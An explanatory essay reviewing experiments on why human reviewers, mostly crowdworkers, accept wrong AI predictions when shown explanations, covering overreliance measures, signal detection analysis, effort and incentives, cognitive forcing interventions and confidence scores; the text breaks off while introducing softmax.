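# Why crowdworkers accept incorrect AI predictions when they are shown explanations

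## The checking task and how its failures are measured

Many organisations use AI systems to propose answers that a person then accepts or rejects. For example, some programs estimate how likely a patient is to return to hospital, for doctors planning care, or how likely a defendant is to reoffend, for judges deciding on bail. Part of the person's job is to catch the system's mistakes, but in experiments people often miss them.

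*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The study included 1,626 people and three tasks. Researchers had hoped that explanations would help people catch wrong answers by letting them notice when the system's reasons made no sense.

The question also matters for scalable oversight (sometimes called amplified oversight), which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Many proposals give the human supervisor help from AI, such as a second model's comments on the first model's work. If this help only makes people agree with the AI more often, it adds little supervision.

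Most of the evidence comes from small, repetitive online tasks. Below, "reviewer" means the person who decides whether to accept or reject the model's answer, and "verdict" means that answer.

### One trial

In the book-review task of Bansal and colleagues, participants read a customer's review and clicked a button to label it positive or negative. An icon marked the button that matched the model's prediction. In one trial, the model wrongly predicted "positive", and its confidence, 62.7%, appeared under the button. The screen also highlighted the review's most positive sentence in the colour of the positive button and, because the confidence was low, the most negative sentence as well. Participants learned whether they were correct immediately after each answer. They labelled 50 reviews and spent about 17 seconds on each.

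The 62.7% is a confidence score, the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. The highlighting is a feature attribution, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction, though in this version of the task one of the researchers picked the sentences by hand. Other experiments show the reviewer example attributions, which are training examples that resemble the input or influenced the prediction. Written explanations give reasons in ordinary language, and a person or a language model may write them.

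The reviewers in these studies are mostly crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs through an online platform such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific, usually without training in the subject. Bansal and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States with at least 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of at least 97%. Candidates then had to label four of six practice reviews correctly. The researchers later excluded anyone who had typically answered in under two seconds or had pressed the same button 50 times. Workers earned 50 cents for taking part, 5 cents per correct answer and 25 cents for a closing survey, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. The model was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it. On average, workers earned $3.35 for 13 minutes of work.

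These conditions are fairly careful, and the filters exclude a larger share of recruits as the task gets harder. For a third task, logic questions from the American law school admission test, only 35% of the 508 recruits passed the screening and finished. The workers in the results are therefore somewhat more diligent and able than the platform's average worker, so their acceptance of wrong verdicts should be harder to dismiss as clicking through without reading.

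### Four outcomes and two rates

An AI prediction can be correct or wrong, and a crowdworker can accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. Like most of the field, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call accepting a wrong prediction overreliance and rejecting a correct one underreliance. They count the other two outcomes, accepting a correct prediction and rejecting a wrong one, as appropriate reliance.

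Two rates describe all four outcomes. The first, *a1*, is the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer accepts, and the second, *a0*, is the share of wrong verdicts they accept. An ideal reviewer has *a1* = 1 and *a0* = 0. A reviewer who accepts everything has 1 for both, and one who tosses a coin has 0.5 for both. A reviewer who rejects every verdict is useless despite having no overreliance (*a0* = 0), so neither rate means much alone.

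Many papers report accuracy, the share of final answers that are right. If the task has two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong verdict always yields the right one, and if *p* is the share of verdicts that are correct, then

accuracy = *p* · *a1* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *a0*).

When most verdicts are correct, accuracy depends mostly on *a1*, so a reviewer who accepts more verdicts, correct and incorrect alike, will look better. If both acceptance rates rise by the same amount, accuracy rises by that amount times (2*p* − 1), which is positive for any model that is right more than half the time.

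In an invented example, a reviewer checks 100 verdicts, of which 80 are correct. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 64 of the 80 correct verdicts and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 72 and 14. Accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, and a paper could fairly report that explanations improved decisions. But the reviewer now catches only 6 of the wrong verdicts, down from 10. With explanations, the reviewer accepts eight more correct verdicts and four more wrong ones, so the explanations make the overall result worse if accepting a wrong verdict does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

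### Separating discrimination from willingness to accept

What one wants to know is whether the reviewer got better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones, or merely more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew up around tasks like spotting a faint signal in noise, has a standard way of splitting the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to the acceptance of AI advice:

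*d′* = *z*(*a1*) − *z*(*a0*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*a1*) + *z*(*a0*)]

The function *z* converts a share into the point on the bell curve below which that share lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, and about 16% below the point one standard deviation under it, so *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

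In the model behind the formulas, each verdict gives the reviewer an impression of how right it looks. These impressions vary, but correct verdicts look more right on average, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct verdicts and one for wrong ones. The reviewer accepts any verdict whose impression falls above a cut-off. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the general model, in which a detector with a *d′* of zero cannot distinguish signal from noise. The acceptance tendency, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative *c* means that the reviewer leans towards accepting, and a positive *c* towards rejecting.

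| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted, of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 78% |
| *a1* and *a0* | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.90 and 0.70 |
| Discrimination *d′* | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Acceptance tendency *c* | −0.42 | −0.90 |

In the invented example, discrimination falls slightly, from about 0.84 to 0.76, while the tendency to accept roughly doubles. Nearly all of the change comes from a lower cut-off. If the reviewer had become readier to accept but discriminated as well as before, accepting 72 correct verdicts would have meant accepting about 13 wrong ones, instead of the 14 in the example. The plain difference *a1* − *a0* drops more noticeably, from 0.30 to 0.20, because it changes when the cut-off moves, even if discrimination stays the same.

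Real results can look like this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants got one fused piece of advice and by 3.8 points when the advice was split into its parts. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that participants got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

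The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which nobody can verify from two rates. They also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because *z* is then infinite, and such rates are common when each person sees few errors. A reviewer in the beer and book tasks of Bansal and colleagues saw only eight wrong verdicts, and anyone who accepted all eight has no finite *d′*. A common correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so that eight out of eight becomes 8.5 out of 9, though the result is still rough with so few errors per person. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction for a different judgement, whether a teammate is a person or an AI.

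### Beating the model alone

Both versions of the invented reviewer are less accurate than the model, which would score 80% on its own. The opposite result, in which a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone, is called complementary performance.

Before 2021, experiments with explanations rarely found complementary performance, in which people working with a model are more accurate than either people or the model alone, and few people seem to have remarked on this. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, and in every one the model alone would have done better still. In a task on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, people with the model 74.6%, and the model 87.0%. If a model is that far ahead, any change that makes people copy it more will count as an improvement. Bansal and colleagues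 therefore used models about as accurate as their participants, and they did find complementary performance. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the model 84%, while people who saw the model's verdict and confidence score reached 89%. People who also saw highlighted words scored 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Institutions have reasons to keep a person involved even when the human-AI team is less accurate than the model alone. Berger and colleagues mention that a human expert can take legal and ethical responsibility for a decision, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. For those purposes, the number of wrong verdicts the person catches may matter more than the team's accuracy.

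### What the reviewer would have answered anyway

Acceptance rates leave something out. A reviewer who accepts a correct verdict may have weighed it well, or may have held the same view before seeing it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer twice, once before they see the verdict and once after, and by counting only the cases in which the first answer and the verdict differ. They define two measures:

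- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was wrong at first and the verdict was correct, the share in which the person moved to the correct verdict.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was correct at first and the verdict was wrong, the share in which the person held on to the correct answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer scores 1 on each. In a test of the measures, 200 Prolific workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance.

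Without explanations, people mostly kept their first answer, whatever the verdict. They kept it even in about 70% of the cases where the verdict was correct and they were not. Schemmer and colleagues therefore read too much into the 71.9% when they take it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Putting the group averages into the formula for *d′* gives about 0.04 without explanations, which means almost no ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, and about 0.23 with them.

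So the experiment is modest evidence in favor of explanations, though its design makes that evidence stronger than it looks. The model was right 86% of the time in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of the verdicts shown were wrong. At *p* = 0.5, accepting verdicts indiscriminately doesn't raise accuracy, so any gain has to come from telling right verdicts from wrong ones. After seeing the verdict, people were 1.6 points less accurate than in their first answers when they got no explanation, and 2.5 points more accurate when they got one. The drawback is that the model errs far more often in this task than anyone would tolerate in practice.

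Studies should report both measures, because an explanation style can compare well on one and badly on the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only feature attributions, but lower relative self-reliance than those who got no explanation.

The choice of cases can even change whether people appear to rely on AI too much or too little. Vasconcelos and colleagues call overreliance the most frequent error in the experimental literature. Berger and colleagues pooled more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets and describe people as too reluctant to take AI advice. When a person and the AI disagreed, the person adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. By the formulas above, these rates give a *d′* of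 about 0.4 and a *c* of about +0.6, a clear lean towards rejecting advice.

But those rates leave out every case in which the person agreed with the AI from the start. We can roughly estimate the rates for all cases from their published averages. Of 100 verdicts, 77 were correct and 23 wrong, and people at first disagreed with 21 of the correct ones and 13 of the wrong ones. If we count the verdicts people already agreed with as well as those they switched to, they accepted about 63 of 77 correct verdicts (82%) and about 13 of 23 wrong ones (55%). This puts *c* at about −0.5, a lean towards accepting, and the rates are close to those of the invented reviewer without explanations. People in these datasets were slow to change their minds and accepted more than half of the wrong verdicts, largely because they made the same mistakes as the model. Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 conditions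 in which the AI gave explanations, several from the 2021 experiments of Bansal and colleagues, and found no consistent change in either discrimination or acceptance tendency.

### Two meanings of overreliance

The word "overreliance" is ambiguous about mistakes that people share with the model. Vasconcelos and colleagues use it for any agreement with a wrong verdict, whereas Schemmer and colleagues use it only when a person gives up a correct answer for a wrong verdict. Under the second definition, a person who was already wrong and stays wrong does not count as overrelying.

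In the invented example, the reviewer sees explanations and accepts 14 of the model's 20 wrong verdicts, so the overreliance rate in the broad sense is 70%. The stricter measure compares the reviewer with people working alone. If people with no AI get 8 of those 20 cases wrong, the verdicts and explanations together account for only 6 additional errors. Without explanations, the broad rate is 50% and there are 2 additional errors. An overseer can use the broad rate to see how many of the model's errors get past the check, and a designer can use the stricter measure to see how much harm the advice does. Such harm does occur. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in studies where people and model were about equally accurate, people did worse on the model's errors than they would have done with no AI partner.

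Researchers have not settled on a definition of overreliance or on which measures to report. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, that set out to measure whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 a measure of overreliance and only 8 one of underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, whether or not it was right. Ten of the experiments use the broad sense of overreliance, ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, and two use a scheme that separately names all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. If a person starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and ends up wrong, the broad sense counts this as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out. The review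 is itself inconsistent, since its text defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in its appendix counts only correct first answers that people changed to incorrect ones.

The measures that Raees and Papangelis tabulate do not include *d′* as a measure of discrimination, so a reader usually has to calculate it from the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect predictions, where a paper gives both. Twenty of the 22 experiments had people answer before they saw the advice. The switching measures require that first answer, but a reviewer whose job is to approve or reject a model's output typically sees the output straight away and has no earlier answer to keep. Twenty of the 22 experiments relied on laypeople or crowdworkers, often for tasks in which they had no particular knowledge or stake.

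## Effort, incentives and the reviewer's own knowledge

Reviewers often accept a wrong verdict without checking it. Some researchers attribute this to quick, intuitive judgment, which people rely on whether or not it serves them. Others think people skip the check because it takes more effort than it is worth to them. If people accept verdicts out of habit, a review process needs something to interrupt that habit, but if they choose to skip the check, they should check more when checking gets easier or when a right answer pays more.

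### Habit or choice

Dual-process theory, familiar from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, holds that people make most decisions with fast, automatic shortcuts (System 1) and only rarely use slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2), which takes effort. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applies the theory to people who work with an AI. It argues that people seldom study each recommendation and its explanation, and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. The mere presence of an explanation can then raise acceptance, because people take it as a sign of competence. Anchoring may also raise acceptance, because someone who sees the AI's verdict before thinking about the problem starts from that verdict and adjusts too little.

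Some evidence suggests that explanations can increase compliance and trust even when they give no information. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people were more likely to let someone use a photocopier if the request included the words "because I have to make copies". They also cite Malin Eiband and colleagues, who found in 2019 that uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones.

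Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that overreliance is inevitable. People rarely use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss, and they overrule a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them. In their account, a reviewer can copy the AI's verdict, do the task alone, or check the verdict, perhaps using an explanation. Each option takes some time and effort and has some chance of giving the right answer. People weigh the time and effort against the chance of being right, often unconsciously, and choose the option that seems best.

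The account is verbal, but some simple arithmetic makes it more concrete. Let *B* be what a right answer is worth to the reviewer, *p* the share of verdicts that are correct, and *q* the reviewer's accuracy after checking. Checking beats copying when

(*q* − *p*) · *B* > cost of checking.

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, checking always reveals the right answer, and reviewers earn one cent per right answer. Checking then earns them an extra fifth of a cent on average, which few people would work for. At 50 cents per right answer, checking earns them an extra ten cents on average.

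An explanation changes only the effort of checking the AI's answer, not the effort of doing the task alone. A reviewer who finds the task too much work will also find checking too much work if it takes about as long. So explanations should reduce overreliance when checking them takes much less effort than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that most earlier experiments didn't meet this condition. Judging whether a review is positive is so easy that an explanation saves no effort, and reading an AI's argument about a difficult passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

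### Five experiments with mazes

To test this, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 Prolific workers mazes with four possible exits and asked which exit was the true one. They chose mazes because they could vary the difficulty without requiring special knowledge. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. In some conditions, the screen also showed the AI's path as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, this line passed through a wall.

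Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it, either on 30 easy and medium mazes, six of which the AI got wrong, or on 15 hard ones. The researchers did not tell them how accurate the AI was. Most participants received a flat $4 for about 20 minutes, so they lost no money by copying every AI answer.

The table shows differences in overreliance, estimated with a statistical model that accounts for variation between people and between mazes. The paper does not name the unit, but the numbers appear to be log-odds. On that scale, a difference of 1 means the odds of accepting a wrong verdict are about 2.7 times as high. Positive numbers mean more overreliance in the condition on the left.

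| More overreliance expected | Less overreliance expected | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes, verdict only | Easy mazes, verdict only | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Easy mazes, verdict only | Easy mazes, highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium mazes, verdict only | Medium mazes, highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard mazes, verdict only | Hard mazes, highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
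| Medium mazes, written directions | Medium mazes, highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard mazes, written directions | Hard mazes, highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Hard mazes, verdict only | Hard mazes, path that stops at the wall | 3.34 | 1.31 to 5.36 |
| Hard mazes, one cent per right answer | Hard mazes, 50 cents per right answer | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

An experiment with 340 people varied task difficulty by using mazes of 10 × 10 (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard) squares. People who saw only the AI's verdict relied on it far more in medium mazes than in easy ones. Adding a highlighted path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted a benefit in medium ones. In hard mazes, the path reduced overreliance. If the estimates are log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong verdict there were nearly six times as high without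 it. Accuracy in hard mazes also rose. Because four out of five verdicts were correct, rejecting more verdicts indiscriminately is unlikely to have produced that gain.

To test a harder explanation, the researchers gave 170 new participants the path in words ("left, up, right, up...") and compared them with people from the first experiment who had seen it as a line. The directions and the line carry the same information, but the directions take much more work to follow. People with written directions overrelied more than people with the line, and about as much as people with no explanation. This counts somewhat against the idea that an explanation raises acceptance just by being there, because people with directions should then have overrelied more than people with no explanation.

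An exploratory experiment tested an easier explanation on hard mazes with 31 new people. Sixteen saw a path that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 saw one that turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong verdict. With 15 people and about three wrong verdicts each, the true acceptance rate could still be several percent, but it is clearly far below the rate with no explanation.

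In an experiment on pay, 114 participants each solved some hard mazes for one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. Higher pay reduced overreliance. As before, a clear explanation in the form of a highlighted path also reduced it, by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36), which was a larger reduction than the fiftyfold rise in pay produced.

In one experiment, 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's verdict and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The offer for the second option started at 50 credits and changed after each of five choices. The researchers took the difference between 100 and the final offer as the value a person placed on the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) for the path than for written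 directions.

At least as printed, the formula for adjusting the offer raises it instead of lowering it when someone takes the explanation a second time in a row. A person who always took the explanation would end at about 33 credits, so the method understates how much the keenest participants valued the explanation. This should be more likely to shrink the differences between conditions than to create them.

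The experiments fit the cost-benefit account well, but Vasconcelos and colleagues had some freedom in finding a task that would show it. They first tried two preregistered experiments with questions about Wikipedia text, in which the explanation highlighted the answer in one paragraph or in five. No large effect appeared, and they stopped both early. They now think five paragraphs were too easy, because many participants reported skimming for key words. They may well be right, but they reached this diagnosis after seeing the data and then moved to a task where an explanation saves an unusual amount of work. The maze experiments therefore show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but give little evidence of how often they will.

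### Whether the reviewer can verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their view, whether it faithfully describes the model's reasoning matters much less for a single decision. They compare useful explanations to solutions of NP-complete problems in computer science, which can take impractically long to find but are quick to check. A path marked through a maze is likewise easier to check than to find.

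On this view, the format of an explanation matters less than the question. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to show where Albert Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence of praise is weak evidence that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may have hated the rest of the film. Fok and Weld also suggest a variant of the maze task in which people must find the nearest of three exits. They expect that showing the path to one exit would not help, because people could not compare it with the other two, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would.

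Fok and Weld sort 29 earlier results, some from the same paper. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and the human-AI team did not achieve complementary performance. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and the team achieved complementary performance. The other three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, are less clear because the team also achieved it without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification when the results were already public. Without an independent measure of verifiability, it is hard to rule out that an explanation's success influenced how they classified it.

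The maze results support them, but a maze is a favourable case for two reasons. First, a reviewer can confirm that an exit is right by checking that the path to it crosses no walls. If the path does cross a wall, the reviewer knows only that the path is bad and still has to find the right exit. Second, the AI's answer in the simulation was always wrong when its path crossed a wall, so participants could catch every error by looking for a crossing. Real models can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one, so a reviewer who rejects every answer with a bad reason will reject some correct ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques for producing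 explanations that are substantially less work to check than the task is to do.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used real models and measured the effect of the AI's answer separately from that of the explanation. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. Participants first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap of the image or written reasons from a language model. After each stage, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

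| | Alone | After the verdict | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

All of the gain in accuracy came from the verdict. The explanation only made people more confident, and its effect did not differ measurably between correct and wrong verdicts. But the sample is small, and the design may have weakened the effect of explanations, since people had already answered twice before they saw one.

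A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues also supports this. They randomly assigned 100 people to different kinds of help with similar puzzles, using a model that was 60% accurate. People working alone scored 24.6%, and people who saw the AI's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Scores did not differ significantly between those who saw only the answer and those who also saw written reasons, a heatmap or probabilities.

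Their third experiment came out differently. Eighty people answered logic questions from the law school admission test, again with a model that was right 60% of the time. They scored 48.5% when shown only the model's answer and 72.5% when also shown reasons written by a language model, which beat the model alone. With the reasons, they agreed with more of the correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%), so these explanations did more than make people agree with the model more often. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of errors, so one of the two is probably a mistake, but the difference in accuracy is large.

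This doesn't fit well with Fok and Weld's classification, which lists written reasons for law school questions as not letting people verify the AI's answer, based on experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert-written reasons from those experiments and found that people scored 55.5% with them, well below the score with the language model's reasons. Perhaps the model's reasons laid out the logic in a way that was easier to check. If so, verifiability depends on how well the explanation is written as well as on the task, and we can't predict from a table of past results where explanations will work.

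Verification also takes knowledge. Fok and Weld borrow a point from research on how groups solve problems, which is that a member who has the right answer can only convince the others if they know enough to recognise it. To check an AI's solution to a maze, a reviewer only has to know that paths can't cross walls, but to check its reading of a prostate scan, they have to know where the prostate is and what a dark patch may mean. In the staged experiment of Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of confidence in a person's own first answer went with about 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting verdict. One would expect this if people can tell when they know something, though confidence is an imperfect guide to knowledge.

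### Making people think first

Some reviewers have the knowledge and still don't use it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, 199 Mechanical Turk workers looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and was right about the main ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another one. People without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of these cases, while people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away found it in only 8%.

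Buçinca and colleagues wanted to know whether they could get people to think before accepting. They borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where doctors use checklists or a deliberate pause to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. They tried three versions:

- Participants made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation.
- Participants waited 30 seconds before the suggestion and explanation appeared.
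- Participants saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button to ask for them.

The three versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the paper pools them.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
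| Right ingredient, AI correct (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing cut agreement with the wrong ingredient by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that forcing also made people rely less on correct suggestions. The paper has no separate figures for correct suggestions, but one can estimate them from the averages because a quarter of the scored meals came with a wrong suggestion. The estimated loss is about five points (last row of the table). Correct suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so this loss cancelled most of the gain.

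Forcing does seem to have made people better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, as well as more sceptical. Using signal detection theory, we can make rough estimates from the group averages: discrimination (*d′*) rises from about 0.2 to about 0.5, while the bias towards accepting (*c*) shrinks from about −0.5 to −0.2. Discrimination remains poor, however, and people with forcing still did much worse on the AI's errors than people with no AI.

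Participants tended to dislike the interfaces that helped them. The more they trusted an interface or wanted to use it again, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. They also rated the forcing versions as more complex. However, the average drops in trust (from 3.91 to 3.72 on a five-point scale) and preference (from 3.78 to 3.62) could be due to chance, so the evidence of dislike is weaker than people often suggest.

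Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing reduced agreement with the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the drop from 50% to 37% was not significant. High scorers improved more on the full task, but they were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing versions less. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no similar effect of the trait in their hard mazes.

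More recent experiments have tried lighter interventions on advice from language models. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two logic questions from the law school test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. One group got plain advice. The others got one of three variants:

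- a disclaimer that urged them to verify the advice,
- highlighting on the words the model was least certain of, or
- an implicit answer, i.e. guidance from which they had to work out the recommended answer themselves.

The interventions reduced overreliance, but they generally also reduced reliance on good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. The experiment had just two of those, so I would not read much into this result until someone repeats it with more. Uncertainty highlighting had the least effect and made people's impressions of the advice worse. The implicit answer helped people stick to their own correct answers in both tasks, but they took significantly longer. Bo and colleagues also found that people's confidence tended to rise more after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the advice than after right ones.

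What the interface asks people to think about may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first proposed a plan and then a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. A control group did neither. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Adding the what-if questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm, yet participants found the what-if questions more helpful. As with the meals, asking people which safeguard they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

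### Long sessions

In most of these experiments, people make dozens of similar decisions in a row. Participants may start out careful, then get bored and begin to copy the AI. If so, the experiments exaggerate how much people copy when they only check an AI's answer now and then. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested this with 47 people who read 50 short biographies and chose each subject's occupation from five options. A model suggested an occupation for each biography and was wrong once in every block of five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

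People became less careful as the session went on. In the single session without explanations, the fitted trend in overreliance rises from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last, while the time spent per biography falls from about 24 seconds to about 10. But people accepted nearly half of the wrong suggestions at the start, before they had much chance to get bored. Judging by these numbers, long sessions make overreliance worse but are not its main cause.

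Short sessions did not clearly help either. In short sessions, overreliance rose among people who saw explanations, as it had in the long session, and fell slightly among those who did not. One analysis found more overreliance in the short sessions overall, but a comparison of each participant's average showed no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ten short sessions annoyed people as much as one long one. With only 47 participants in four groups, the detailed results are noisy. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants answered only four questions each and still relied too much on bad advice.

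### When following the model is reasonable

A different objection is that many of these reviewers are behaving sensibly. If the model is usually better than you, following it is a good policy, even though you will sometimes be wrong as a result. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If that person is unsure and goes with the AI, they have made a good decision, and it seems odd to call it overreliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

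They therefore distinguish two ways of judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance, the usual standard, depends on whether the verdict turns out to be correct. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. The difference is clearest where chance plays a part. Two loan applicants may look identical on paper and receive the same prediction, yet one repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, the loan officer was right to trust the prediction in one case and wrong in the other, although nothing in the files distinguished the applicants.

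This objection is strong for some of the experiments above. In the meal task, copying every suggestion would have given the right ingredient 75% of the time, while people got 42% right alone and 56% or 57% with the AI. A participant who copied everything would have had the worst possible overreliance but a better score than almost any group average in the study. The objection also applies to the visual puzzles of Cohen and colleagues, where people working alone scored far below the model. It applies less to the mazes, because people and the simulated AI were about equally accurate there. But copying still saved effort, and in the experiments with flat pay it didn't reduce participants' earnings.

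I think the objection shows that the reviewers acted reasonably, but not that their review was useful. A person who goes only by the model's track record can at best match the model, so they add no protection against its errors. To do better, they need a way to tell which cases the model gets wrong. Fok and Weld mention photographers, who usually leave the exposure to the camera but set it themselves in snow because they know the automatic setting is unreliable there. In the meal task, the photo contained the missing evidence, and about half of the people without AI found it.

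A missed error can harm a hospital or a bank far more than it harms the reviewer who let it through. When it does, *B* in the inequality above is much larger for the organisation than for the reviewer, so the organisation may want a check that isn't worth the reviewer's time. The organisation can narrow this gap by paying reviewers for the errors they catch or by making errors easier to find, but telling them to be careful changes neither side of the inequality.

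## Confidence scores

A confidence score takes a second to read, and if the model's mistakes tend to have low scores, it helps the reviewer decide which verdicts to check. Reviewers follow confidence scores, often closely, but they don't always make better decisions as a result. This is partly because many errors have high scores and partly because reviewers are often no more accurate than the model when the score is low.

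### Where the number comes from

A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, usually computes a raw score *z* for each category. It then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, most often with a formula known as softmax:

*p_k* = exp(*z_k*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*)

The model picks the category with the highest probability, and the interface shows that probability as the confidence score. If two categories have raw scores of 3 and 0, the model picks the first with 95% confidence.

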